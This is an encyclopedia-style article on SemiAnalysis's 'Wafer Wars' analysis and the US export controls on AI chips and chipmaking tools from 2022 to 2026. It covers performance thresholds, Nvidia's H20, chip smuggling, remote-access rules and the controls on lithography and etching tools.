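# SemiAnalysis's "Wafer Wars" and the US Chip Export Controls of 2023 and 2024

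## The article and the rules it analysed

*Wafer Wars* analyses US limits on China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published it in its newsletter on 24 October 2023. Dylan Patel, who founded the firm, wrote it with Myron Xie, Daniel Nishball and Wega Chu. The article examines a package of rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had released a week earlier, on 17 October. BIS is the agency in the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, the rules on which goods companies may sell abroad and to whom.

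The article's date matters because BIS has rewritten these rules several times. Its next large revision, on memory and chipmaking tools, came on 2 December 2024, more than thirteen months after the article, so *Wafer Wars* does not cover it. Policy has since loosened in places. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

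Most of the article is free to read. The last part, on China's retaliation, is behind a paywall.

### SemiAnalysis and its clients

SemiAnalysis says its newsletter has more than 318,000 subscribers, including executives, engineers and investors. It also sells data models of the chip supply chain to institutions and does consulting work. Its *Core Research* offers clients "predictive modeling" of export controls. The Information, a technology news outlet, described Patel in a 2026 profile as a hybrid of media, tech and investing.

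These interests shape what the article covers. Much of *Wafer Wars* is about the earnings of companies that sell chipmaking machines and whether their Chinese revenue will last. Investors pay for that forecast and lose money if it is wrong, so the firm has a reason to be accurate about shipments and sales. It has less at stake in whether a given rule makes anyone safer. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* now restrict staff trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities, and the firm issues no buy or sell ratings.

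The sourcing is a bigger problem for an outside reader, because the firm introduces several of its most important numbers with "we hear" and names no source. Policy analysts still use its work. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cited later SemiAnalysis articles on how Chinese firms get around the rules.

### Chips, wafers and nodes

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Factories, or fabs, make many chips at a time on a thin silicon disc called a wafer, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. Logic chips do calculations, and memory chips hold data. DRAM is a computer's working memory, while NAND flash keeps files when the power is off. A process node, such as "7 nanometre" (7 nm), is a generation of manufacturing technique. A smaller number means that more transistors, the switches that make up the circuit, fit into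 the same area, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

AI developers need the most advanced chips. They train a large model by dividing an enormous amount of arithmetic among thousands of logic chips, each of which sits idle unless it has fast memory beside it. Companies in the United States and a few allied countries dominate the supply of these chips, the software used to design them and the machines used to make them. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government saw this concentration as an opportunity.

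AI chips are also large, which makes them hard to manufacture. *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules by the research firm Rhodium Group, illustrates this with an example. A wafer fits about 600 of Apple's A13 phone chips but only 66 of Nvidia's A100 AI chips, which are eight times the size. If each wafer has 20 random defects and each defect ruins one chip, 580 of the phone chips still work, a yield of 97%, but only 46 of the A100s do, a yield of 70%. A fab that makes phone chips well may therefore still struggle with AI chips.

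### What the first controls tried to do

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The first broad controls followed on 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips. Officials justified the controls on the grounds that China used such chips in weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

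An export control can work in three ways, and the 2022 rules used them all:

- *By item.* BIS puts a product on a list, and a seller needs a licence to ship it to certain countries, whoever the buyer is. Nvidia needed one to sell an A100 to any customer in China.
- *By end use.* The licence depends on what the buyer will do with the product. An unlisted cleaning machine can go freely to a Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips, but needs a licence if the fab makes 14 nm ones.
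- *By named company.* BIS puts an organisation on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell to it. Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company, is the best-known case.

The end-use control applied to advanced fabs, which BIS defined as those making logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nm or less, or NAND with 128 or more layers. BIS would presume denial of licence requests for fabs owned by Chinese companies and decide case by case for foreign-owned fabs in China. Americans now also needed a licence to help any of these advanced fabs develop or produce chips, even if no US product was involved.

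Much of the equipment comes from outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the dominant maker of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. US law applies to foreign-made goods in two ways.

The de minimis threshold limits how much of a foreign-made product's value can come from controlled US parts before US export law applies. In *Part 734*, its regulation on the reach of that law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the usual threshold for goods going to China at 25%. A Dutch machine would therefore be covered if controlled US parts made up 30% of its value, but not if they made up 20%. BIS can lower the threshold to zero for particular goods, and did so for some lithography machines in October 2023.

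The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a company made the product. A Taiwanese fab that uses US machines to make a chip for Huawei falls under US law even if the chip contains no US parts. BIS wrote that version of the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign fabs. Both routes bring a product under US law but do not themselves ban it. Controls by item, end use or company then determine whether the seller needs a licence.

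SemiAnalysis doubted from the start that the tool controls would hold. In *China and USA Are Officially At Economic War*, published the same day as the 2022 rules, it pointed out that no machine is specific to 16 nm. A fab can make 232-layer NAND on the same tools as 64-layer NAND. So a seller cannot tell from the machine whether it will be used to make restricted chips, and has to rely on what the customer reports. The firm also noticed that the foreign direct product rule did not cover the new bans on specific tools, which left foreign toolmakers free to take business from American ones.

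### "US Sanctions Have Failed"

Eleven months later the firm went much further. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) argued in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise: US Sanctions Have Failed*, published on 12 September, that the controls were not stopping China from making or buying advanced chips.

The main evidence in "Wafer Wars" was the Kirin 9000S, the processor in a new Huawei phone. SMIC, China's leading contract maker of logic chips, had produced it on a 7 nm process, well past the 14 nm limit. In tests it performed about as well as Qualcomm phone chips that were one or two years old. SMIC had made it with equipment it could still import. ASML's 1980i lithography machines were legal to sell to China, and TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, had used the same series for its own 7 nm chips. Most of the other tools in a 7 nm fab also work at 28 nm. Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC bought them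 "for 28nm" and then used them for 7 nm, and that US end-use checks failed to catch this.

"Wafer Wars" then estimated that SMIC could make over 10 million AI chip dies a year, each the size of Nvidia's H100, at a fab that processes 30,000 wafers a month with a 50% yield. The arithmetic holds, because 360,000 wafers a year, at Rhodium Group's figure of 66 large dies per wafer and a 50% yield, would give about 12 million working dies.

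The 50% yield is the weak point. The evidence for good yields at SMIC was a set of remarks from unnamed sources in China, some clean-looking microscope images, and the small variation between phones. "Wafer Wars" conceded that none of it was "bullet proof", and all of it concerned a phone chip. The article's sources put SMIC's defect rate at about 0.14, which in the industry's usual unit means 0.14 defects per square centimetre. The simplest yield formula, e^(−area × defect density), gives 87% for a phone chip of about one square centimetre and 31% for a die the size of an A100. Chip companies recover some of the loss by selling dies with the faulty sections switched off. Even at 31%, the fab would turn out more than 7 million good dies a year, so its potential capacity would still be large. This is an estimate of what a fully equipped fab could make, and each die would still need memory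 and packaging before it became an AI processor.

China could also buy chips. The 2022 rules restricted a processor only if it combined high computing power with links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 and H100 to 400, left their computing power and memory speed unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. Patel and colleagues wrote that the test allowed a company to export a chip with ten times the H100's computing power as long as its links ran at 500. They expected China to have more than a million Nvidia chips of A100 class or better by the end of 2024. By comparison, they estimated that OpenAI used about 24,000 A100s to train GPT-4.

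This assessment has held up well on the facts. CSIS also concluded that BIS had put too much weight on link speed and had underestimated what SMIC could do with older lithography machines. Whether the controls "failed" depends on their goal. If the aim was to keep China from making chips below 14 nm at all, the Huawei phone shows that they failed. But Sullivan's stated aim was a lead, and TSMC had reached 7 nm in 2018, five years before Huawei's phone. The controls were also less than a year old, so it was too early to tell whether that gap would widen.

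Patel and colleagues took the stricter view, writing that "half measures will not work". They listed twenty further measures, including limits on chemicals, design software, joint ventures, and lithography machines and their servicing, but said they were not specifically advocating any of them.

### Two verdicts on the October 2023 rules

BIS released its revision, which ran to more than 400 pages, five weeks after that article. It changed the test for AI chips, extended the list of controlled tools, and put two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List. *Wafer Wars* assesses whether these changes fixed what SemiAnalysis had just called a failure, and reaches different conclusions for chips and for tools.

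Patel and colleagues judged the new chip limits "very strong" and thought they closed most of the loopholes. BIS had dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, and had added a limit on computing power relative to chip size. Patel and colleagues were confident that Nvidia could not design a chip to get around these rules, but within weeks Nvidia announced the H20, a new chip for China.

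"Wafer Wars" called the changes to the controls on chipmaking tools "much less impactful". Equipment makers could keep shipping tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines to China, because some of the most important restrictions applied only to fabs that counted as advanced. Equipment for making DRAM also remained largely unrestricted, a gap that BIS revisited in December 2024.

The article's verdict on the tool controls limits the value of its verdict on the chip controls, because a ban on selling AI chips to China holds the country back only until it can make enough of its own, which depends on the chipmaking machines it can buy. Patel and colleagues already expected Huawei to fill the gap Nvidia was leaving with a new 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

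Rhodium Group disagreed that the tool rules were weak, calling them a "heavy blow" to China's chipmakers. Its analysts noted that the rules covered more of the older lithography machines and burdened sellers with verifying that none of their equipment served advanced production. They thought SMIC might eventually make AI chips at 7 nm, but at high cost and with low yields. Rhodium and SemiAnalysis agreed on most of the technical facts but differed over whether anyone could reliably check what a Chinese fab does with a machine after delivery. SemiAnalysis had believed since 2022 that nobody could.

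## Performance limits on AI chips

Chip companies release new designs every year, so BIS controls AI chips mainly by performance, not by name. The 2022 rules limited computing power to a score of 4,800, but only for chips with fast links. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 and its H100 about 15,800. The A800 and H800 have the same scores and were exempt only because their links are slower. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

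BIS considered link speed because the thousands of chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and slow links delay them. But Nvidia's cut in link speed to 400 gigabytes per second made little difference in real use. BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the October 2023 chip rule, that some chips outside the old limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

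BIS added the limit on computing power relative to chip size to stop Chinese companies from buying many smaller chips, each below the 4,800 threshold, and connecting them. Dropping the link-speed condition alone would not have prevented this.

### The formulas and thresholds

BIS calls its measure of computing power total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

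MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the computation in a neural network. The industry counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

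The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic dies with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

The two measures combine into four tiers. For data-centre chips going to China, they work like this:

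| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, which BIS presumes it will deny |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence, which BIS presumes it will deny |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | to notify BIS and wait 25 days for any objection |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | to notify BIS and wait 25 days for any objection |

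The density limit restricts Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, even though its TPP is only 40% of the main limit. The L4 performs about 242 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 242 × 8 = 1,936. Its die measures about 294 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.6 and puts it in the second tier. The restriction surprised Patel and colleagues, who thought the L4 was well below anything that even China hawks wanted to ban. But BIS's reasoning is easy to follow, since three L4s have more computing power than one A100.

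Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800 TPP. At 4,800 or above, the seller can use the 25-day notice. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,300, so it was not exempt. Patel and colleagues expected the government to license it because it was not a data-centre product. Nvidia did not wait for a decision, and in December 2023 it released the RTX 4090 D for China, which scores about 4,700 and needs neither a licence nor a notice. The forecast was reasonable, but there is no public sign that BIS cleared the original card.

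SemiAnalysis also thought that one reading of the rule might catch the weaker RTX 4080, which multiplies 8-bit numbers but keeps the running total in 16 bits. The rule's definition excludes that reading because it counts only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. The card's 320 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 8 bits, give it a TPP of 2,560.

### How the H20 got through

Patel and colleagues argued that Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules" with another chip for China, even a completely new design. They thought the density limit would push Nvidia back to something like its V100 from 2017, and that no chip within the limits could efficiently run large transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. When the rule came out, Patel had said in *New Export Controls!*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, that it was "near perfect" at closing the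 gaps.

Sixteen days after *Wafer Wars*, SemiAnalysis reported that it had been wrong. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) revealed that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and planned mass production within a month. They admitted their surprise and wrote that one was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished language model to answer users).

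The H20 is commonly reported to perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of about 814 square millimetres. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. A TPP of 2,400 would have put it in the third tier, and a density of 3.2 in the fourth. Its TPP is a little over 1% below the 2,400 threshold.

Nvidia lowered the chip's performance density by using a full-size H100 die with about 85% of its computing power disabled. The regulation excludes only silicon made on older processes, so every square millimetre of a modern die counts towards the area, whether or not its circuits are switched on. *Wafer Wars* had nevertheless dismissed the idea of lowering a chip's density with blank silicon, on the grounds that the regulation accounted for it.

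The forecast was mostly right about raw computing power. Nvidia did have to go most of the way back to the level of its 2017 V100, which scores 2,000. But the forecast missed memory speed. The H20 reads data from its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 0.9 for the V100 and 3.35 for the H100. No tier in the rule counts memory speed, and even the old 600-gigabyte limit covered only traffic between processors.

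Memory speed matters because of how a language model writes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, which makes 70 gigabytes:

- *Reading the parameters* takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21.
- *Doing the arithmetic*, roughly 140 billion operations, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond.

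When a chip serves one user, it uses very little of its computing power, and the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100, close to the SemiAnalysis figure. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. In this simplified example, the H100 becomes faster at about 45 simultaneous requests. Training also depends much more on arithmetic, which the H100 does nearly seven times as fast.

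The rule therefore still did much of what BIS intended, since officials had designed it around the training of large models. Its weakness was treating inference as secondary. Patel had already explained on ChinaTalk why that was a mistake. By his figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 processors, while Microsoft would need hundreds of thousands to offer its Copilot assistant to customers. But neither he nor his fellow guest Doug O'Laughlin noticed that the rule did not cover memory. O'Laughlin even said that the rule's "memory bandwidth restriction" made it so hard to evade.

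### From the H20 to the H200

The government did not act on the H20 until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the chip and for any other that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. In July the administration reversed course and said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

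The H200, which President Trump approved for sale that December, is far more powerful. It has faster memory than the H100 and the same computing power, with a TPP more than three times the limit of 4,800. BIS wrote the new policy into its rules in January 2026, offering case-by-case review to chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The memory limit was new, but BIS set both limits high enough for the H200 to qualify.

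Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. He thinks smuggling and remote access matter much more, together probably providing almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Smuggled chips

Patel said on ChinaTalk in October 2023 that contraband chips would not be hard to buy because they are small, but that China could not smuggle in "billions of dollars worth every quarter." His firm's later estimates suggest that he underestimated the scale of smuggling.

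In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (November 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, measured by electricity use, had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia made to comply with the rules, such as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted it into as many as 1.5 million processors, or one kilowatt each. The real number is probably lower, because newer chips use more than that once cooling and networking are included.

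The estimate comes from a model of chip production and destinations that SemiAnalysis sells to clients, and outsiders cannot check it. However, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, provides supporting evidence from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia is counted as an export to Malaysia by Taiwan and as an import from Taiwan by China. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

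Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps are normal in trade data, and this customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. They use price to distinguish the AI servers. The shipments they trace through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is far too much for an ordinary server but about right for one full of AI chips. They therefore count at least $11 billion of AI hardware in 2026.

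The price makes it likely that these are AI servers, but it does not prove that they are illegal, because licensed H200s could appear in the same statistics. At eight chips and $400,000 per server, Grunewald's 40,000 H200s would account for about $2 billion, leaving most of the total unexplained.

The trade data also support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Grunewald describes a Thai company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would need over 100 megawatts. At that rate, $11 billion of hardware would use around 0.45 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and the private model. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but they give the details only to subscribers.

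Nvidia has publicly addressed individual cases more than the total. The best known is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said it had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia also says it cut the company off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found large imports after that date.

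The October 2022 export controls restricted AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market with interconnect bandwidth below the limit. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the bandwidth criterion and set new thresholds based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by applicable die area. The strictest controls covered data center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The new rules covered both the A800 and the H800.

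### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

The October 2023 rules stopped Chinese companies from buying restricted chips for their subsidiaries abroad, but the companies could still rent computing power over the internet instead of smuggling chips. BIS knew about the problem and asked for comments on it. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, pointed out at the time that the rules did not prevent the Chinese internet company Tencent from training a model on Amazon's cloud. Megaspeed later built a business renting chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

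BIS addressed the gap three years later, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) stated that the rule was intended to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. It also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

Under the main test described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or a few other countries. That equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading its chips over linked buildings. Operators that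 were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. To stop resale to China, BIS had extended its controls to dozens of countries in 2023, but not to these five. Nanos and colleagues write that companies in the supply chain have reacted strongly, citing reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

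A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, although this would suit inference better than training one large model. The test depends on what the seller knows, so a customer that hides its Chinese ownership may still pass. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the details.

### The case for selling limited chips

Huang and others who favour sales believe China will get AI computing power whether or not American companies sell it. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they argue, they will buy from Huawei, and their orders will pay for the factories and software that China still lacks. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. Supporters argue that selling slightly outdated American chips keeps Chinese developers writing software for American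 hardware, funds American research, and lets Washington threaten to cut off the supply later. They also tend to expect AI to advance gradually, so they do not think a temporary lead in computing power would be decisive.

The opposing camp, which includes the AI company Anthropic, thinks the lead could matter a great deal in the next few years, as AI systems begin to help build their successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the gap between US computing power and the amount available to Chinese companies under two scenarios. In the first, Washington strikes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through US cloud providers. In the second, it enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences.

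| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures allow a rough test of the argument that controls backfire. Even if strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and a deal keeps it slow, as the argument's supporters claim, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict controls give the United States a larger lead in 2027. On Rhodium Group's numbers, the case for selling therefore has to rest on revenue and on the leverage that comes from China's dependence. That leverage is doubtful as long as Beijing keeps trying to do without American chips. It is also weaker for chips sold outright than for rented ones, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer but Nvidia cannot take back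 an H200.

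## Controls on chipmaking tools

Lithography machines are the most important machines China needs to make its own AI chips, because they determine how fine a pattern a fab can print. ASML's best ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Netherlands blocked their sale to China in 2019 under American pressure. *Wafer Wars* is mostly about the previous generation, immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water.

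### Overlay and multi-patterning

The finest lines an immersion machine can print are about 38 nanometres wide, with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 76 nanometres. The densest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats roughly every 40 nanometres. Fabs get around this limit by printing a single layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. The machine prints one set of lines, then another set in the gaps.

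This works only if the passes line up. Suppose each new line should sit 38 nanometres from its neighbours, but the second pass lands 3 nanometres too far to the right. The spacing is then 41 nanometres on one side and 35 on the other, and a larger error could make the lines touch and ruin the chip. Engineers call this error overlay, and a lower figure means a better machine. The most demanding layers of a 7 nm chip need three or four passes, according to *Litho World & Commerce*, an analysis written for ChinaTalk by Graphien, an anonymous chip engineer.

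The export rules' limit on overlay, the misalignment between a chip's layers, applies to a single machine. Fabs normally send each wafer through whichever machine is free, which keeps production moving but nearly doubles the error. A fab without the best machines can instead keep a wafer on one machine for its hardest layers, run more slowly, measure more often and redo any misaligned layer. These steps all take machine time, and in Graphien's example, redoing 30% of the layers requires 30% more machines. An overlay limit therefore makes 7 nm chips more expensive but not impossible, and the Chinese government is willing to cover SMIC's extra costs.

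### The 1980i and "advanced" fabs

The Dutch rules of June 2023 restricted machines with an overlay below 1.5 nanometres. They covered ASML's 2000i series and everything newer, but not the 1980i, which SMIC used to make its 7 nm chips. In October 2023 BIS raised the limit to 2.4 nanometres, which covers the 1980i. BIS could apply this limit to Dutch machines because it had cut the de minimis threshold for US content to zero for machines between the two limits. Patel and colleagues thought ASML would need many years to design out all the US content.

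Graphien considered the new limit well chosen and expected it to block 7 nm production at the companies it applied to. Patel and colleagues objected that it applied to so few companies. A 1980i needed a US licence only if the buyer would use it to develop or make advanced chips. By their account, SMIC made its 7 nm chips at two sites, SN1 and SN2, and ASML could keep shipping the machine to every other SMIC fab. ASML told investors that the rule affected "a handful of fabs", while China had more than 100 built or under construction. ASML expected to lose 10 to 15% of its Chinese shipments, which Patel and colleagues calculated to be 5 to 7% of its revenue that quarter.

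"Wafer Wars" argued that Chinese companies could easily get around a rule that restricted tools only for advanced fabs, by switching a mature fab to advanced chips once it was full of imported machines or by moving the machines to another fab.

SMIC may not need to move legally imported tools to use them for advanced chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis article published a year after *Wafer Wars*, described two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One fab makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, while the other officially makes only older chips and could import most tools freely. SMIC could therefore send a half-finished 7 nm wafer across the bridge, process it on a legally imported machine and bring it back.

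Patel and colleagues had no direct evidence that SMIC does this. They inferred it from the layout, which is reasonable, since a company has little reason to connect two clean rooms that share no work. But the leak must have limits. SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, and in late 2024 it was still in the low tens of thousands, which is hard to explain if it could get every machine it wanted.

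### Etching tools

After lithography, a fab etches the pattern into the wafer. The 2022 rules covered only anisotropic dry etching, which cuts mainly in one direction, normally straight down, and makes deep, narrow trenches. The October 2023 rules added isotropic etching, which removes material equally in all directions, so it can also cut sideways underneath another layer. *Wafer Wars* reverses the two terms, describing anisotropic etching as sideways and isotropic as vertical.

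BIS added controls on etching tools that work sideways because they are used to make gate-all-around transistors, the successor to the design used in 7 nm chips. To make these transistors, a fab stacks thin sheets of silicon and silicon-germanium, then removes the silicon-germanium from between the silicon sheets. Only an etch that works sideways can reach it. BIS also restricted wet etching tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. These additions were mostly meant to keep China from making the next generation of chips and did little about the 7 nm chips SMIC was already making.

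### Who was buying the machines

In the third quarter of 2023, ASML earned 46% of its revenue in China, and Lam Research, the largest maker of etching tools, earned 48%. Lam's sales in China had doubled in three months to $1.67 billion. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron had not yet reported, so Patel and colleagues assumed similar shares for them and projected that the four companies would sell $8.7 billion of equipment in China that quarter. The previous record was $5.8 billion, in 2021. The industry was in a downturn elsewhere.

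The companies said Chinese customers wanted the machines for mature chips, the kind used in electric cars, factory equipment and solar installations. ASML added that it was filling Chinese orders because customers in other countries had postponed theirs, an explanation Patel and colleagues called "convenient to say the least." Lam said it followed strict compliance rules and that customers probably misused tools less often than people feared.

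The sales figures cannot settle the matter because the quarter ended before BIS released the October 2023 rules. They show only how Chinese companies behaved under the 2022 rules while expecting stricter ones. Much of the surge was probably stockpiling. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Greg Allen, an analyst at CSIS, said that Chinese companies had bought three to five years' worth of equipment and that ASML's customers there could not install it as fast as it arrived. This also weakens the companies' reassurances, because nobody can yet say how a fab will use a machine it has not installed.

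In the same discussion, Patel said that the toolmakers' sales in China dipped briefly after the October 2023 rules, then recovered as buyers found new gaps in them.

### Offshore factories and unlisted fabs

*Fab Whack-A-Mole*, published on 28 October 2024, described how those gaps worked. One was offshore production. Lam could not ship an isotropic etch chamber to China from its American factories. But it could legally sell the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia, even to a Chinese company on the Entity List, as long as no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Applied Materials and KLA, which makes inspection tools, used factories in Singapore in the same way.

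The other gap was in the Entity List. Patel and colleagues traced a network of chip companies that they believe Huawei controls, many of which BIS had not listed. Pengjin, a start-up that could import nearly all Western tools, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Another unlisted company, Pensun, had built a fab next to SMIC. As with the wafer bridge, the evidence is that the buildings are close together, and nobody had seen the companies transfer tools.

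SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, up 27% from 2023 and from almost nothing in 2022. That would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. The total depends on which companies count as Huawei's, and Huawei does not publish a list.

By then, a year after declaring that the sanctions had failed, the firm was calling the existing controls "effective" but in need of constant updating. It estimated that China was about five years behind in advanced logic. It wanted officials to treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable and to assume that officials cannot control what a fab does with a tool once the tool is in China.

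### The industry's warning

Toolmakers lobbied against tighter rules. Two Californian members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Alex Padilla, wrote to the Commerce Department in 2024 that some companies risked a "death spiral". They feared that foreign competitors would take the Chinese sales that American companies lost, so China would still get its tools and the American companies would have less money for research.

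Patel and colleagues called this absurd. In the two years since the first controls, American toolmakers had kept their revenue near record levels, raised their profit margins and spent more on research. Applied Materials estimated that the rules had shut it out of more than 10% of the Chinese market, yet it grew faster than the industry. Lam lost the Chinese flash memory maker YMTC, perhaps its largest customer, and recovered within a year.

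The toolmakers' good results are weaker evidence than they look, because SemiAnalysis itself attributes them mainly to China. The companies prospered by selling through gaps in the rules, which does not show that they would prosper if BIS closed those gaps. Even Lam's recovery came partly from Chinese memory makers that it could still supply. Newer figures have the same problem. There has been no death spiral, but sales to China have not really been cut off. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned $19 billion there in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, although direct shipments from the United States fell by 34%.

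Patel and colleagues partly agreed with the industry about foreign competition. They accepted that if Washington bans exports of a tool that Japan still sells, American companies lose the business and China still gets the tool. Their example was the very cold etching process used for the most advanced flash memory, for which only Lam and Tokyo Electron make equipment. They thought a ban on simpler tools would make little difference, since subsidised Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC would take that market anyway. For advanced tools, they proposed either an agreement with the allies or a zero de minimis threshold, which would let the United States block Japanese and Dutch machines on its own. They admitted that this would anger the allies and bring severe retaliation from China, but thought AI was important enough to justify it.

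### The rules of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its next revision five weeks later. Its summary, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and 140 additions to the Entity List. Most of the additions were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, but some were fabs, including Pensun. The revision also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

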